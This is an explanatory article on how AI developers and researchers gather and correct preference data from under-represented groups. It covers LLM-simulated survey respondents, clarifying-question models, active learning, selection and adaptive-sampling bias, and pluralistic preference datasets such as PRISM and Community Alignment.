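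The groups are also less equal in size in the analysis than in the tournaments, because a person recruited for an age group also counts towards an ethnic group. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which reuses HUMAINE votes on 15 models, lists 14,266 votes for the largest ethnic group and 1,392 for the smallest. Partial pooling would pull the smallest group's scores most strongly towards the overall average.

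### Pew's digital twins

Weighting needs at least a few answers from every group. Simulation seems to remove that requirement, because a language model can generate answers for anyone described to it.

Pew tested this on three surveys, conducted between January and April 2026, of its American Trends Panel, whose members it recruits at random. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a "digital twin" for each person, with 6,700 twins in the first survey, 3,398 in the second and 4,981 in the third. Claude Opus 4.6 played the twins. It received each person's demographic details, religious attendance and voting history, along with 71 items from an earlier survey about their political and social views. GPT-5.1, in the role of a social scientist, added remarks about what these facts might imply. Claude then answered the questions one at a time, in the order the real person had seen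 them, with its previous answers in view. Pew applied its usual survey weights to the twins' answers.

These conditions were favourable because every twin represented someone who had already told Pew a great deal about their opinions. An agent that simulates people who refuse to answer will usually know far less about them.

Across nearly 300 questions, the twins' results still differed from the real ones by an average of 12 percentage points, and by more than 15 points on about 28% of questions. Pew Research Center gives these averages for the three surveys:

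| Group | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All adults | 12.4 |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 16.1 |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 13.6 |
| White | 12.5 |
| Asian | 13.5 |
| Hispanic | 13.9 |
| Black | 15.1 |

On a yes-or-no question that splits the country evenly, a random sample of 11 people would also be off by about 12 points on average, provided that all of them answered. For Black adults, a random sample of seven would be enough to match the twins. Adding more twins wouldn't help, because Claude would make the same mistakes about them.

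The error for all adults is lower than the error for either party because some mistakes cancel out. An agent that checked only its national totals would overestimate how well it understood Republicans and Democrats. On some questions, one group's error is large enough to distort the total. According to Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026), approval of Donald Trump fell from 37% in January to 34% in April, while the twins' estimate was 46% both times. Their estimates for Democrats were off by only 1 to 3 points. Among Republicans, real approval fell from 72% to 69%, but the twins' estimate stayed at 88%. Part of the problem is that a model trained on older text misses recent changes in a group's opinions.

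### The answers that simulated respondents never give

The twins also agreed with each other far too often. Pew Research Center found that on 47% of questions, at least one option attracted no twins, which never happened with the real panel. For example, 5% of Americans sleep four hours or less a night and 11% want abortion to be illegal in all cases, compared with 0% of the twins in both cases.

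Views that were common within a group became nearly universal among its simulated twins. Among Hispanic adults, 43% said they were at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup, compared with 97% of their twins. Among Democrats, 45% thought billionaires were bad for the country, compared with 86% of their twins. The twins were about a quarter as likely as real people to answer "not sure".

One likely reason is that Claude gave each twin the answer that best fitted its profile. Suppose 60% of people with a certain profile support a policy and 40% oppose it. If every twin with that profile gives the likeliest answer, support among those twins will be 100%, even though each guess was reasonable. A view that isn't the most common in any demographic group would disappear completely. This is a serious problem for an agent trying to find minority preferences, because people who share a minority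 preference often have little else in common.

A fixed correction wouldn't remove simulated respondents' errors, because the errors change with the model. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) compares Claude's and GPT-5.1's simulations of the same 6,700 people. The average error was 11.4 points for Claude and 13.3 for GPT-5.1, but Claude's answers tended towards the middle of a scale and GPT-5.1's towards the ends. Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, 65% approved of him very strongly, compared with 46% of their simulated versions from Claude and 88% from GPT-5.1. An agent would need real answers to determine which way to adjust the simulated ones.

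Both models are several versions old, and Pew accepts that newer ones could make smaller errors. The survey company Verasight, which sells access to real respondents, found that larger models and more data didn't help. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, report that twins came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The small error on approval contrasts with Pew's 9- and 12-point errors. The two tests suggest that simulation is least dependable on questions pollsters have rarely asked, where an agent would have the most reason to use it.

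### Calibrating simulated respondents to real survey totals

The system in *Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2025) invents up to 300 respondents with different values, habits and political outlooks, rather than imitating particular people. It generates more of the kinds of respondent that produce varied answers. It then weights the respondents so that the total weight of those who chose each answer is as close as possible to that answer's share in the real survey. A penalty on the weights removes many of the respondents. The researchers fitted the weights on 85% of a survey's questions and tested them on the other 15%.

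On 14 older Pew surveys, the average squared error was 0.014 (a typical error of about 12 percentage points). It was 0.025 (about 16 points) when a model made up respondents from the survey's topic alone, and 0.029 (about 17 points) when their profiles came from census data, although the researchers fitted weights in the same way for both. On a survey about science, counting every invented respondent equally instead of using the fitted weights raised the typical error from about 9 points to 18.

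The 12-point error isn't directly comparable with that of Pew's twins, though it looks no better. Squaring the errors gives large misses more influence than they have in Pew's average, the questions were different, and Wang and colleagues mainly used Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and cheaper model. Simulating a survey cost them about 80 cents. They propose their method as a benchmark that any approach using personal data should have to beat, and it isn't clear that Pew's twins would beat it.

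The method has to start from a real survey, and the researchers claim only that it predicts answers to other questions in that survey. If some people were missing from the survey, the weights will reproduce the views of those who answered. Weights also can't restore an answer that no simulated respondent gives. Because the method fits only the totals, it can match them with the wrong mix of people.

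Results from the World Values Survey show how a low average error can hide errors on the questions where a population is most distinctive. The typical error was about 12 points for the US and Britain but more than 15 for Hong Kong. Wang and colleagues then reweighted the respondents invented for the US to match Hong Kong's totals, and the average error was lower than with respondents invented for Hong Kong. But on the questions where Hong Kong and the US differed most, the respondents invented for Hong Kong more often gave the better prediction. An agent that chose between the two sets by average error would pick the American one, and would tend to do worse on the questions where people in Hong Kong are least like Americans.

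## An assistant that decides when to ask a question

Weighting and simulation fill in the preferences of people an agent didn't reach, but an assistant that is already talking to someone can ask them what they want. Questions take up the user's time, so assistants guess much of what people want. For example, someone who requests a picture of a robot under a tree hasn't said what kind of tree, so the assistant has to pick one. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) analyzes how many questions such an assistant should ask and who is worse off when it guesses.

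### A model of asking and guessing

The model represents a user's wishes as a list of n yes-or-no features, such as whether to include each of n sights in a holiday itinerary. Users come from two clusters. Every feature starts at 0 for users in the first cluster and at 1 for users in the second. Each feature then flips with probability p, which is below one half, so users mostly resemble their cluster but have some tastes of their own.

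The assistant knows p and the size of each cluster, but it can't ask users which cluster they belong to. It asks about k features, follows the answers, and guesses the rest. With B wrong guesses, the user's utility is

U = n − k − B

Asking about a feature therefore guarantees that the assistant gets it right, but lowers utility by as much as a wrong guess would. Asking helps only if the answer also improves the assistant's guesses about other features. To maximise average utility, the assistant works out which cluster the user more likely belongs to and uses that cluster's default for every feature it hasn't asked about.

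The following example uses Park and colleagues' formula but does not appear in their paper. Suppose there are 10 features, p is 0.1, and 20% of users belong to the minority cluster. An assistant that asks no questions guesses the majority's default for all 10 features. On average, it gets 9 right for a majority user and 1 for a minority user, so the average utility is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4.

If the assistant asks one question, an answer typical of the majority makes it 97% sure that the user is in the majority. The opposite answer makes it 69% sure that the user is in the minority, so it switches to guessing the minority's typical features. In both clusters, 90% of users give the answer typical of their cluster, and the assistant gets 8.1 of their other nine features right on average. For the remaining 10%, it picks the wrong cluster and gets 0.9 right on average. Expected utility is therefore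 0.9 × 8.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 7.38 in both clusters.

One question would raise the minority's utility from 1 to 7.38 and lower the majority's from 9 to 7.38. The average would fall by 0.02, so an assistant that maximises the average asks nothing. Asking more questions wouldn't raise the average either. After two questions, only eight features are left to guess, and even an assistant that always identified the right cluster would average 7.2.

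The assistant narrowly decides not to ask here. It would ask one question if the minority were larger than 20.25%, or if the penalty for a question were less than 0.98 times the penalty for a wrong guess. For smaller minorities, the penalty for a question has to be much lower. With a minority of 10%, the assistant asks only if the penalty for each question is less than about 0.41 times the penalty for a wrong guess.

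Park and colleagues find the same pattern more generally. When 90% of users are in one cluster and there are only 3 or 6 features, never asking is best on average, whatever the value of p. With 30 features, one or two questions can be worthwhile, because each answer informs more guesses. When p is close to one half, asking doesn't help anyone much, since one answer reveals little about a person's other preferences. But a small minority gets poor guesses even when p is low and a single answer would have identified most of its members.

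The assistant in the model also knows exactly how large the minority is. An agent that learned this from the hypothetical town, where self-selection reduced the minority's share of the answers to 9%, would estimate that 9% of users were in the minority. With p at 0.1, one unusual answer would no longer change its guesses, because the user would still be more likely to be an untypical member of the majority. Even if its designers made it ask one question, a minority user's utility would be only 0.9.

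### Giving more weight to the worst-off

Designers can also change what the assistant maximises. Park and colleagues use a standard measure of welfare with a parameter γ (gamma) for aversion to inequality:

W = average of U^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

When γ is 0, this is ordinary average utility. As γ grows, gains to people with low utility count for more. At γ = 0.5, the assistant in effect averages the square roots of people's utilities. In the example above, this average is 2.55 with no question and 2.63 with one, so a moderate concern for inequality is enough to make the assistant ask.

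A stronger concern doesn't always lead to more questions. With 25 features, p at 0.1 and clusters of equal size, the best number of questions is 4 when γ is 2, rises to 6 when γ is 5, and falls to 2 when γ is 10. Asking about every feature would treat everyone equally, but everyone's utility would be 0, because asking would lower utility by as much as the answers raised it. As γ becomes very large, the best policy is to ask nothing.

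Aversion to inequality also makes the assistant mix the two clusters' defaults when it guesses, instead of using one cluster's default for everything. In the extreme case, with equal clusters, suppose it has asked about 20 of 40 features and received 12 answers of one kind and 8 of the other. It then guesses the remaining 20 in the same proportion. This makes it less likely that anyone gets a result they dislike completely, though most people get a less accurate one.

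Park and colleagues tested the assistant on rankings of 10 kinds of sushi by 5,000 people. They coded each person's top two as 1 and the other eight as 0, and counted each question as 0.3 times as bad as a wrong guess. A decision tree chose which kinds to ask about, and the assistant guessed the rest from the answers. Average utility was highest with 4 questions, but utility then varied considerably between users. The best number of questions rose to 9 when γ was 5 and to all 10 when γ was 10.

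The last result is hard to reconcile with their formula. Everyone has exactly two favourites, so an assistant that asked nothing and guessed "not a favourite" for all ten would make two mistakes per person, giving everyone a utility of 8. Asking all ten questions leaves everyone with 10 − 3 = 7, which is worse for every user and no more equal. The test is therefore weak evidence for asking more questions, and it doesn't identify a minority group that would benefit. Park and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including that the model subtracts the same amount of utility per question for every user. Someone typing in a second language may find questions more tiring than the average user.

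### Choosing the next question

The model fixes the number of questions in advance, and changing this assumption changes the result in the example. Suppose the assistant asks one question, adds a second only if the first answer is unusual for the majority, and switches to the minority's default if both answers are unusual. By the same arithmetic, utility is 7.95 for the majority and 5.99 for the minority, an average of 7.56. This is higher than the 7.4 from asking nothing, so even an assistant that cares only about the average should now ask. Most majority users answer one question, and most minority users answer two.

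*VISTA* (2026), a system that adapts a language model to a user's values, also varies the number of questions from person to person. Like the system of Ding and colleagues, it picks the question whose answer it predicts will reveal the most, here about how the user would respond to a set of target questions. Researchers call this active learning because the system chooses its own data. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) train a model to do something similar in conversation. They start from complete user profiles, generate questions about them, and remove the answers one at a time. The model then learns to ask the questions that recover the missing parts.

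How informative a question is depends on the answers the system expects, and *VISTA* learns those expectations from earlier respondents. Suppose half of them said yes to question A, while only 5% said yes to question B. If the answers reveal nothing about other questions, A yields 1 bit of information on average and B about 0.29. A system with time for one question will choose A, although B identifies the 5%. B ranks higher only if its answer helps predict answers to many other questions, and the system can learn that only if the earlier respondents included enough of the 5%.

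Developers also use active learning to collect training data. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) presents a system that selects which outputs to compare, and warns that it may amplify biases in the prompts, the annotators or the automated judges. Some systems also choose the annotators, favouring those predicted to be most useful, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026).

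### When random questions do as well

Active learning should need fewer questions than choosing questions at random. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated people who chose between pairs of cases, such as two patients who need the same kidney. Most of these people gave each feature of a case, such as years on the waiting list, a fixed weight and added up the results.

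Keswani and colleagues compared random questions with two active methods. The first asks the question whose answer its current model is least able to predict. The second, a Bayesian method, tracks many possible sets of weights and asks the question that should best distinguish them. They gave each simulated person up to 50 comparisons and checked how well each method predicted the answers to 1,000 other comparisons. Both active methods beat random questions while people's weights stayed the same. The researchers then broke three assumptions behind active learning.

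The first assumption was that preferences are stable. With 10 features, when a person's weights changed after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active methods then did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because they had chosen their questions to suit preferences the person no longer held. With 5 features, the Bayesian method usually recovered, in some cases within 10 comparisons. Real people's weights change too. In a kidney-allocation study that Keswani and colleagues cite, participants answered 60 comparisons a day for 10 days, and many weighted the patients' features differently from one day to the next.

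The second was that the agent's model can represent how people decide. Some simulated people used if-then rules, such as favouring anyone over 50, or considered information the agent didn't have. As the mismatch grew, the advantage of active learning shrank until it disappeared. This is the failure most likely to affect a minority group, because designers tend to include the features that matter to most people. If a few respondents care about something else, the agent will keep asking them precise questions about the wrong things. *GUIDE* (2026) partly addresses this by letting a language model propose new dimensions of preference during the conversation, which the system validates before using.

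The third assumption was that answers contain little noise. The Bayesian method still did better when people made mistakes more often between options of similar value, which is roughly what the Bradley–Terry model describes. But when the weights varied from one question to the next, neither active method had much advantage.

Keswani and colleagues suggest discarding early answers or giving recent ones more weight, and allowing for more complex preferences from the start. Most of these fixes require designers to know beforehand which assumption will fail. The study used only simulated people, so it shows that active learning can fail in these ways but not how often it does. A simple precaution would be to give some respondents random questions and compare the predictions for each group.

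### Correcting for answers that were never recorded

To choose good questions, an agent first needs data about what people tend to like, and those data may already be skewed. Music listeners mostly rate songs they chose to play, so a few popular songs collect most of the ratings. *A First Look at Selection Bias in Preference Elicitation for Recommendation* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2023) examines how this skew affects a system that asks people about topics, such as genres, before recommending anything.

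They corrected the bias with inverse-probability weighting, which divides each recorded rating by its probability of being recorded. A rating with a 10% chance of being recorded counts ten times, standing in for nine similar ratings that are missing. In the hypothetical town, each majority answer would count twice and each minority answer five times. This is the same correction as post-stratification, and it has the same weakness if the people who answer are not typical of their group.

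Gupta and colleagues found no public dataset of real elicitation conversations, so they built a substitute from Yahoo music ratings by 15,400 users. They tested on the dataset's separate set of ratings for randomly chosen songs. They grouped the songs into artificial topics and predicted each user's rating of each topic. With 50 topics, the correction reduced the average error from 1.31 to 0.83. A score for how well the system ranked each user's top three topics, where 1 is perfect, rose only slightly, from 0.748 to 0.755.

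In a second test, with fully simulated users, the researchers varied how strongly people favoured rating things they liked. When this bias was strongest, the correction improved both the predicted ratings and the ranking. When it was weak, predictions still improved but the ranking score fell slightly, from 0.761 to 0.751. Gupta and colleagues suspect that data with weak bias hold too little information about preferences for the ranking to benefit. A recommender mostly needs the ranking, so the correction is worth using only when the bias is large. The researchers report only averages over all users, so the effect on small groups is unknown.

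### Why adaptive data underestimate

An agent can create a selection bias, even if everyone answers honestly, by continuing to try options that have done well and dropping those that have done badly. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proved that the average recorded result for each option then tends to be too low.

Suppose users like an option half the time, so its true mean is 0.5. The agent tries it once and records 1 if the user liked it and 0 if not. It tries the option a second time only if the first result was 1.

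- If the first result is 0, the agent stops, and the recorded mean is 0. This happens half the time.
- If the first result is 1, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The recorded mean is then 0.5 or 1, which averages 0.75.

The expected recorded mean is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, although each result was an unbiased measure of how much users like the option. This is because a lucky start leads to more trials, which pull the mean back towards the truth, while an unlucky start ends the trials and leaves the low mean uncorrected.

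Nie and colleagues' proof needs two conditions. Other things being equal, a better record for an option must never make the agent less likely to choose it. And when the agent passes over an option, that option's record must not affect which of the others it picks. Many common algorithms for trying out options satisfy both conditions, so the proof applies to an agent that uses one of them to learn what people like by repeatedly offering them whatever seems most popular. A system like *VISTA*, which looks for informative answers whether or not they are favourable, need not meet the first condition, so the proof doesn't automatically apply to it.

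In one of Nie and colleagues' simulations, two options had true means of 1.0 and 0.75. An agent that always chose the option with the better record had a bias of −0.29 after 8 trials, larger in size than the 0.25 difference between the options. After 1,000 trials the bias was still −0.2, because the agent had often settled on one option and never returned to the other. With algorithms that kept returning to neglected options, the bias of the best option shrank towards zero.

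The underestimate applies to every option, so it doesn't favour the majority by itself. It hurts a small group more if the agent keeps a separate record for each group, because the bias is usually largest when there are few trials. Suppose an agent serves 800 majority users and 200 minority users. Half of each group likes an option, but the first user to try it in each group dislikes it. The agent then offers it at random to 5% of each group, adding 40 trials in the majority and 10 in the minority. On average, the recorded mean recovers to 0.49 in the majority but only 0.45 in the minority. If both groups like the option equally, combining their records would remove most of this disadvantage.

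Combining records causes a different problem when the groups disagree. Suppose the agent tries each option on one random user and drops it after a bad result. If everyone in the minority likes an option and nobody in the majority does, the agent will drop it 80% of the time. If the preferences were reversed, it would drop the option only 20% of the time. The agent may be right that the minority's option is unpopular overall, but after dropping it, the agent can no longer learn who likes it.

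### What exploration costs

The usual remedy is exploration, which means sometimes choosing an option at random instead of the one that looks best. This lets the agent retry options that did badly at first by chance. It also makes inverse-probability weighting possible, because the probability of choosing each option is known. Without randomness, the agent has no chance of choosing a rejected option, so there are no new results from that option to weight.

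The weights can be very large. If an agent explores 10% of the time among five options, it may choose an unpromising one with a probability of only 2%. A result from that option then counts 50 times, so one unusual user can shift the whole estimate. Nie and colleagues tested weighting in simulations with 8 to 40 trials. It removed the bias but raised the average squared error to between 244% and 399% of its uncorrected level, so with so few trials the biased estimate was more accurate on average.

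Two other corrections have smaller drawbacks. The agent can take two results each time it tries an option, using one to choose its next action and the other to make the estimate. This also removes the bias, with a squared error of 101% to 135% of the original, but it leaves only half the data for the estimate. Nie and colleagues' own method adds some randomness to the agent's choices, then accounts for how those choices depended on earlier results. It removed most of the bias and reduced the squared error to between 40% and 99% of the original. All of these methods depend on how the agent collects its data, so designers have to plan for them from the start.

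Exploration also has a downside for users, because some of them get an option that the agent expects them to like less. This affects a larger share of people in a small group. To learn about an option equally well in both groups, the agent might need 100 random trials in each, which would involve one in eight of the 800 majority users and half of the 200 minority users.

The majority's presence can also change how well exploration works for the minority. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) studies a standard algorithm that favours options whose value is still uncertain. It measures the minority's total loss compared with always getting the best option. In an example based on driving directions, this loss grew with the square root of the number of users when the algorithm served everyone, but stayed below a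 fixed limit when it served only the minority. Conflicting interests can't explain the difference, because in the paper's model a single policy is best for everybody.

In a slightly different version of the example, the minority instead did much better when the majority was present. Raghavan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always match the better of the two outcomes. Serving each group separately is therefore not a safe general rule, because it sometimes deprives the minority of useful data.

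They also found that deliberate exploration is unnecessary if the options available to successive users vary enough at random. An agent that always picks what looks best then learns almost as well as any other, and the harm to the minority nearly disappears. The variation gives the agent information it would otherwise have to get by experimenting on people. An agent that keeps offering the same few options can't rely on this variation.

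## The Community Alignment dataset and the choice of options shown

Retrying neglected options helps an agent only if the options differ in ways people care about. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are procrastinating and asks if they can chat. The agent generates four replies and asks people which one they like best:

- A agrees to chat and asks what is on the person's mind.
- B agrees to chat and asks what the person is putting off.
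- C agrees to chat and adds that everybody procrastinates.
- D agrees to chat and suggests that talking about the task might help.

Some people would prefer a reply that tells them to spend five minutes on the task first. None of the replies does that, but these people still have to choose one. If they pick A because it is the shortest, the agent learns that they like short replies.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of them at Meta, got roughly these four replies when they tested OpenAI's GPT-4o for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). They argue that preference datasets often contain too little variety to show what a diverse population wants.

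The Bradley–Terry model shows why. Suppose the value of reply x to a person is

u(x) = q(x) + w × v(x)

Here q(x) is how well written the reply is, v(x) is how strongly it urges the person to work, and w is how much the person likes being urged. The choice between x and y then depends on

u(x) − u(y) = q(x) − q(y) + w × (v(x) − v(y))

If none of the replies shown urges anyone to work, v is 0 for every reply and w has no effect on which one people choose. People who love being urged to work then make the same choices as people who hate it, so the agent could question all 1,000 people in the hypothetical town and still learn nothing about w. A reward model trained on their choices would still score a reply that urges work, but only by extrapolating from that reply's other features.

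### PRISM's wider range of people

An earlier project, PRISM, focused mainly on who answers. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including American and British samples roughly matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. A public dataset from Anthropic that preceded PRISM has 169,352 comparisons by only 115 people.

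In late 2023, most participants held six conversations with chatbots on topics they chose. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", which the system stored as a number from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two replies per turn.

The ratings confirmed that the results depend on who is asked. The small model Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall. In the American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a person's first choice when it appeared among the opening replies.

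But PRISM could not show whether someone would have preferred a reply that none of the 21 models gave. Low ratings for all four replies would suggest that something was missing, but not what. Participants could describe it in written feedback, but standard training methods use only the ratings or choices. Later turns offered even less variety because both replies came from the same model. Kirk and colleagues found that these replies were more alike and their ratings closer together.

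PRISM also had only one rater per conversation. Two people who gave different ratings had usually asked different questions, so it is hard to separate differences in taste from differences in topic. Kirk and colleagues could compare people more directly only when several of them asked nearly the same thing, such as whether God exists. *PRISM-X* (2026) still uses the dataset for research on personalised models because few others link detailed profiles of people to their choices in conversation.

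### How people's preferences vary compared with models' replies

Zhang and colleagues deliberately assembled options that differed. They paired each of 60 everyday requests, such as one for productivity tips or a funny wedding toast, with four replies. One was the ordinary reply from Llama 3.3, a Meta model. The researchers selected the other three by hand, so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced. YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries (the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India), and each person picked a favourite reply for 20 of the requests.

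About 70% of the requests tested one of two scales based on the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, such as individual autonomy and tolerance. People within each country differed widely on both scales, but the five countries looked similar. An agent that tailored its options to each country would miss most of this variation.

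The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models and had GPT-4o judge which values each reply expressed. On replies the researchers had also labelled, GPT-4o matched their labels 80% to 91% of the time. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular-rational side of one scale and the self-expression side of the other. Only 41% of people's scores were in the range the models covered. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented replies. All 21 models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may behave differently.

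The 41% figure excludes every choice of Llama's ordinary reply. People chose that reply 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the ordinary reply usually expressed secular or self-expression values, so two of the four options usually expressed those values. That is a sensible reason, but the exclusion also hides how many people were content with the ordinary reply. They may have shared the values it expressed or just found it better written.

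The exclusion also leaves little data about each person. Each American saw about 14 requests that tested the two scales and, on average, chose something other than the ordinary reply for five or six of them, or about three per scale. Someone with no leaning who picked at random among the three selected replies would still score off-centre about three times out of four. Part of the spread between people is therefore noise, whereas the models' scores average over many more requests.

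Noise can't explain why the models cluster on one side, though. When Zhang and colleagues put the excluded choices back, people's scores shifted towards self-expression but stayed balanced between traditional and secular values. So the evidence that models neglect traditional values is stronger than the evidence that they neglect survival values.

### Generating dissimilar candidates

Developers usually get candidate replies by giving a model the same request several times. The model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At the usual temperature of 1, only 15% of four-reply sets included a reply that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that expressed survival values. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help, because different wording can express the same values.

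If each reply independently has a chance p of expressing traditional values, the chance that at least one of four does is

1 − (1 − p)⁴

For this to equal 15%, p must be about 4%. The agent would then need 23 replies for a 60% chance of including a traditional one, or more if p varies between requests, and few people would read that many replies to a question about procrastination.

To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues have the model write all four replies at once, instructing it to "generate four responses that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the share of sets with a traditional reply from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival reply from 30% to 53%, although the instruction didn't name either value. For the request about procrastination, one of GPT-4o's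 new replies suggested spending just five minutes on the task.

To test whether a model could learn each kind of value from such replies, the researchers took the opening messages from PRISM and paired them with three sets of candidate replies. GPT-4o played a person who always chose the reply that best expressed one kind of value, such as traditional values. The researchers trained Llama models on these choices, and GPT-4o compared each trained model's replies with the original model's. A model that had learned nothing would win about 50% of these comparisons.

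The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on chosen and rejected replies without a separate reward model:

| Value to learn | Similar replies from one model | PRISM's replies from 21 models | Dissimilar replies from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
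| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

Using 21 models instead of one helped a little, but asking one model for replies that express different values helped much more. Even secular-rational values became easier to learn, though most models already express them. To learn any value, the training method needs some replies that express it and others that don't.

Dissimilar replies did not help in every test. A smaller Llama model that was given ten example choices in its prompt, instead of being retrained, won 43% of comparisons on survival values when the examples used dissimilar replies and 49% when they used PRISM's. A reinforcement learning method mostly showed large gains from dissimilar replies. But the researchers often had to penalise the model more for changing its behaviour when it trained on similar replies, because it otherwise collapsed into refusing requests. The weaker penalty for dissimilar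 replies may account for part of the gains.

GPT-4o both made the choices and graded the results. Zhang and colleagues defend this by saying they were testing whether a model could learn the judge's preferences, whatever they were. However, each training set contained the choices of a single, very consistent judge, so the test shows that a model can learn traditional values when the options display them, but not that it would learn them from a 20% minority whose choices were mixed in with everyone else's.

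### The dataset and its limits

Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds are in languages other than English. People chose among four replies at each turn of a conversation. In the first turn, three came from the new method and one was Llama's ordinary reply. In later turns, all four came from the new method. At least ten people judged the same replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree about them, which PRISM rarely allowed.

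However, all the variety in the replies comes from Llama, so the dataset can't reveal a preference for anything Llama doesn't produce when asked for diverse values. In the earlier test, 40% of the sets still had no traditional reply. The researchers also acknowledge that they have weaker evidence for the remedy than for the problem, because they measured the improvement on only two scales.

The dataset also didn't solve the problem of who answers. People over 55 had trouble with the software and needed help by video call. They made up 12% of American participants, 8% of French participants and 4% of Indian participants. About 77% of the American participants had completed a degree after secondary school. The instructions were in English, so the dataset may not represent people who don't speak it. The researchers identified a subset of 2,215 people that is roughly balanced by age, gender and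 ethnicity, but they couldn't balance it by education.

### Strength of feeling and acceptability

Even with varied options, a comparison shows only which reply someone likes more. Suppose 60 of 100 people slightly prefer reply X to reply Y but would be happy with either, while the other 40 find only Y acceptable. X wins 60 to 40, although Y would have satisfied all 100. Allowing ties, as HUMAINE does, helps only a little, because a tie can mean that both replies are good or that neither is.

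PRISM's slider records how much better a person finds one reply than another. Kirk and colleagues caution that ratings take more effort and contain more noise than choices, and that they are harder to compare between people. For example, two people who like a reply equally may rate it 80 and 60.

A simpler alternative is to ask people whether each reply is acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried this with 20 people in Malaysia. They based their prompts on topics from Malaysian online forums, social media and podcasts, and generated three replies to each with three different language models. Three randomly assigned participants judged the replies to each of 107 prompts. They could accept any number of replies, including none, and gave a short reason for each decision.

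In 70% of the 321 judgements, the participant accepted more than one reply. A forced choice would have recorded one acceptable reply as the winner and the others as losers. Sometimes more than one answer is right, depending on the point of view. For example, Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

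Chua and colleagues put more emphasis on their finding that, for 79% of prompts, at least two of the three replies were each acceptable to a majority of the people who judged them. They call the additional replies a "hidden consensus" that is lost when developers keep only the most accepted reply. But participants accepted 65% of replies overall. If each of them had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more replies with majority support. The 79% therefore shows that people were willing to accept several replies, but not that they agreed on which ones.

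Replies in the third position had majority support on 73 prompts but won on only 14. That gap depends partly on how the researchers broke ties, because two or more replies tied for first place on 44 prompts. With only 20 participants, the study can't estimate how common any of this is in Malaysia, and the researchers don't claim it can. It does show that a yes-or-no question about each reply can collect information that a forced choice discards.

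### Open-ended questions

Choices and judgements of acceptability don't explain why someone likes a reply. PRISM's participants wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave before they talked to the chatbots. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorted all 1,500 answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, appearing in 49% of answers, and no other value reached 25%.

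People who asked for truthfulness often meant different things. Some wanted the AI to rely on expert consensus, some wanted it to present all sides so they could decide for themselves, and others wanted it to state unpopular claims they felt it was suppressing. An AI that always deferred to experts would please the first group and annoy the third. If both groups choose a reply because it seems more truthful, a comparison records the same preference for each.

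Some answers also directly conflicted. About 15% of people mentioned whether an AI should seem human. Of these, 57% wanted it to, 33% did not, and the rest had mixed views. Other people set conditions, such as that the AI should never sound human unless the user requests it. People can't express that condition by choosing once between a warm reply and a neutral one.

The replies people choose can even conflict with what they say they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked the facts in 50 PRISM conversations. Twelve replies made factual claims, and 9 of these contained at least one error. In two cases, the participant had chosen the reply with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates how an agent could learn to be less accurate from people who value accuracy but can't spot the errors.

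Open-ended answers have their own weaknesses. PRISM's participants wrote about 40 words on average and may not have mentioned qualities they took for granted. The question gave professional help and storytelling as examples of situations that might call for different behaviour, which probably prompted some of the conditional answers. Two people who sorted the same sample of answers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Written principles may also predict choices poorly. In a separate part of the survey, participants rated how important qualities such as creativity were to them, and Kirk and colleagues found only a weak relationship between these ratings and the reasons people later gave for preferring a model.

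Open-ended questions are probably most useful alongside comparisons. Participants in Community Alignment explained their choice in 44% of comparisons, which gives an agent some evidence of whether they were reacting to a reply's values or its style. But they had to write their explanations in English, even when the conversation was in Hindi or Portuguese, so people who struggle with English may have explained less.

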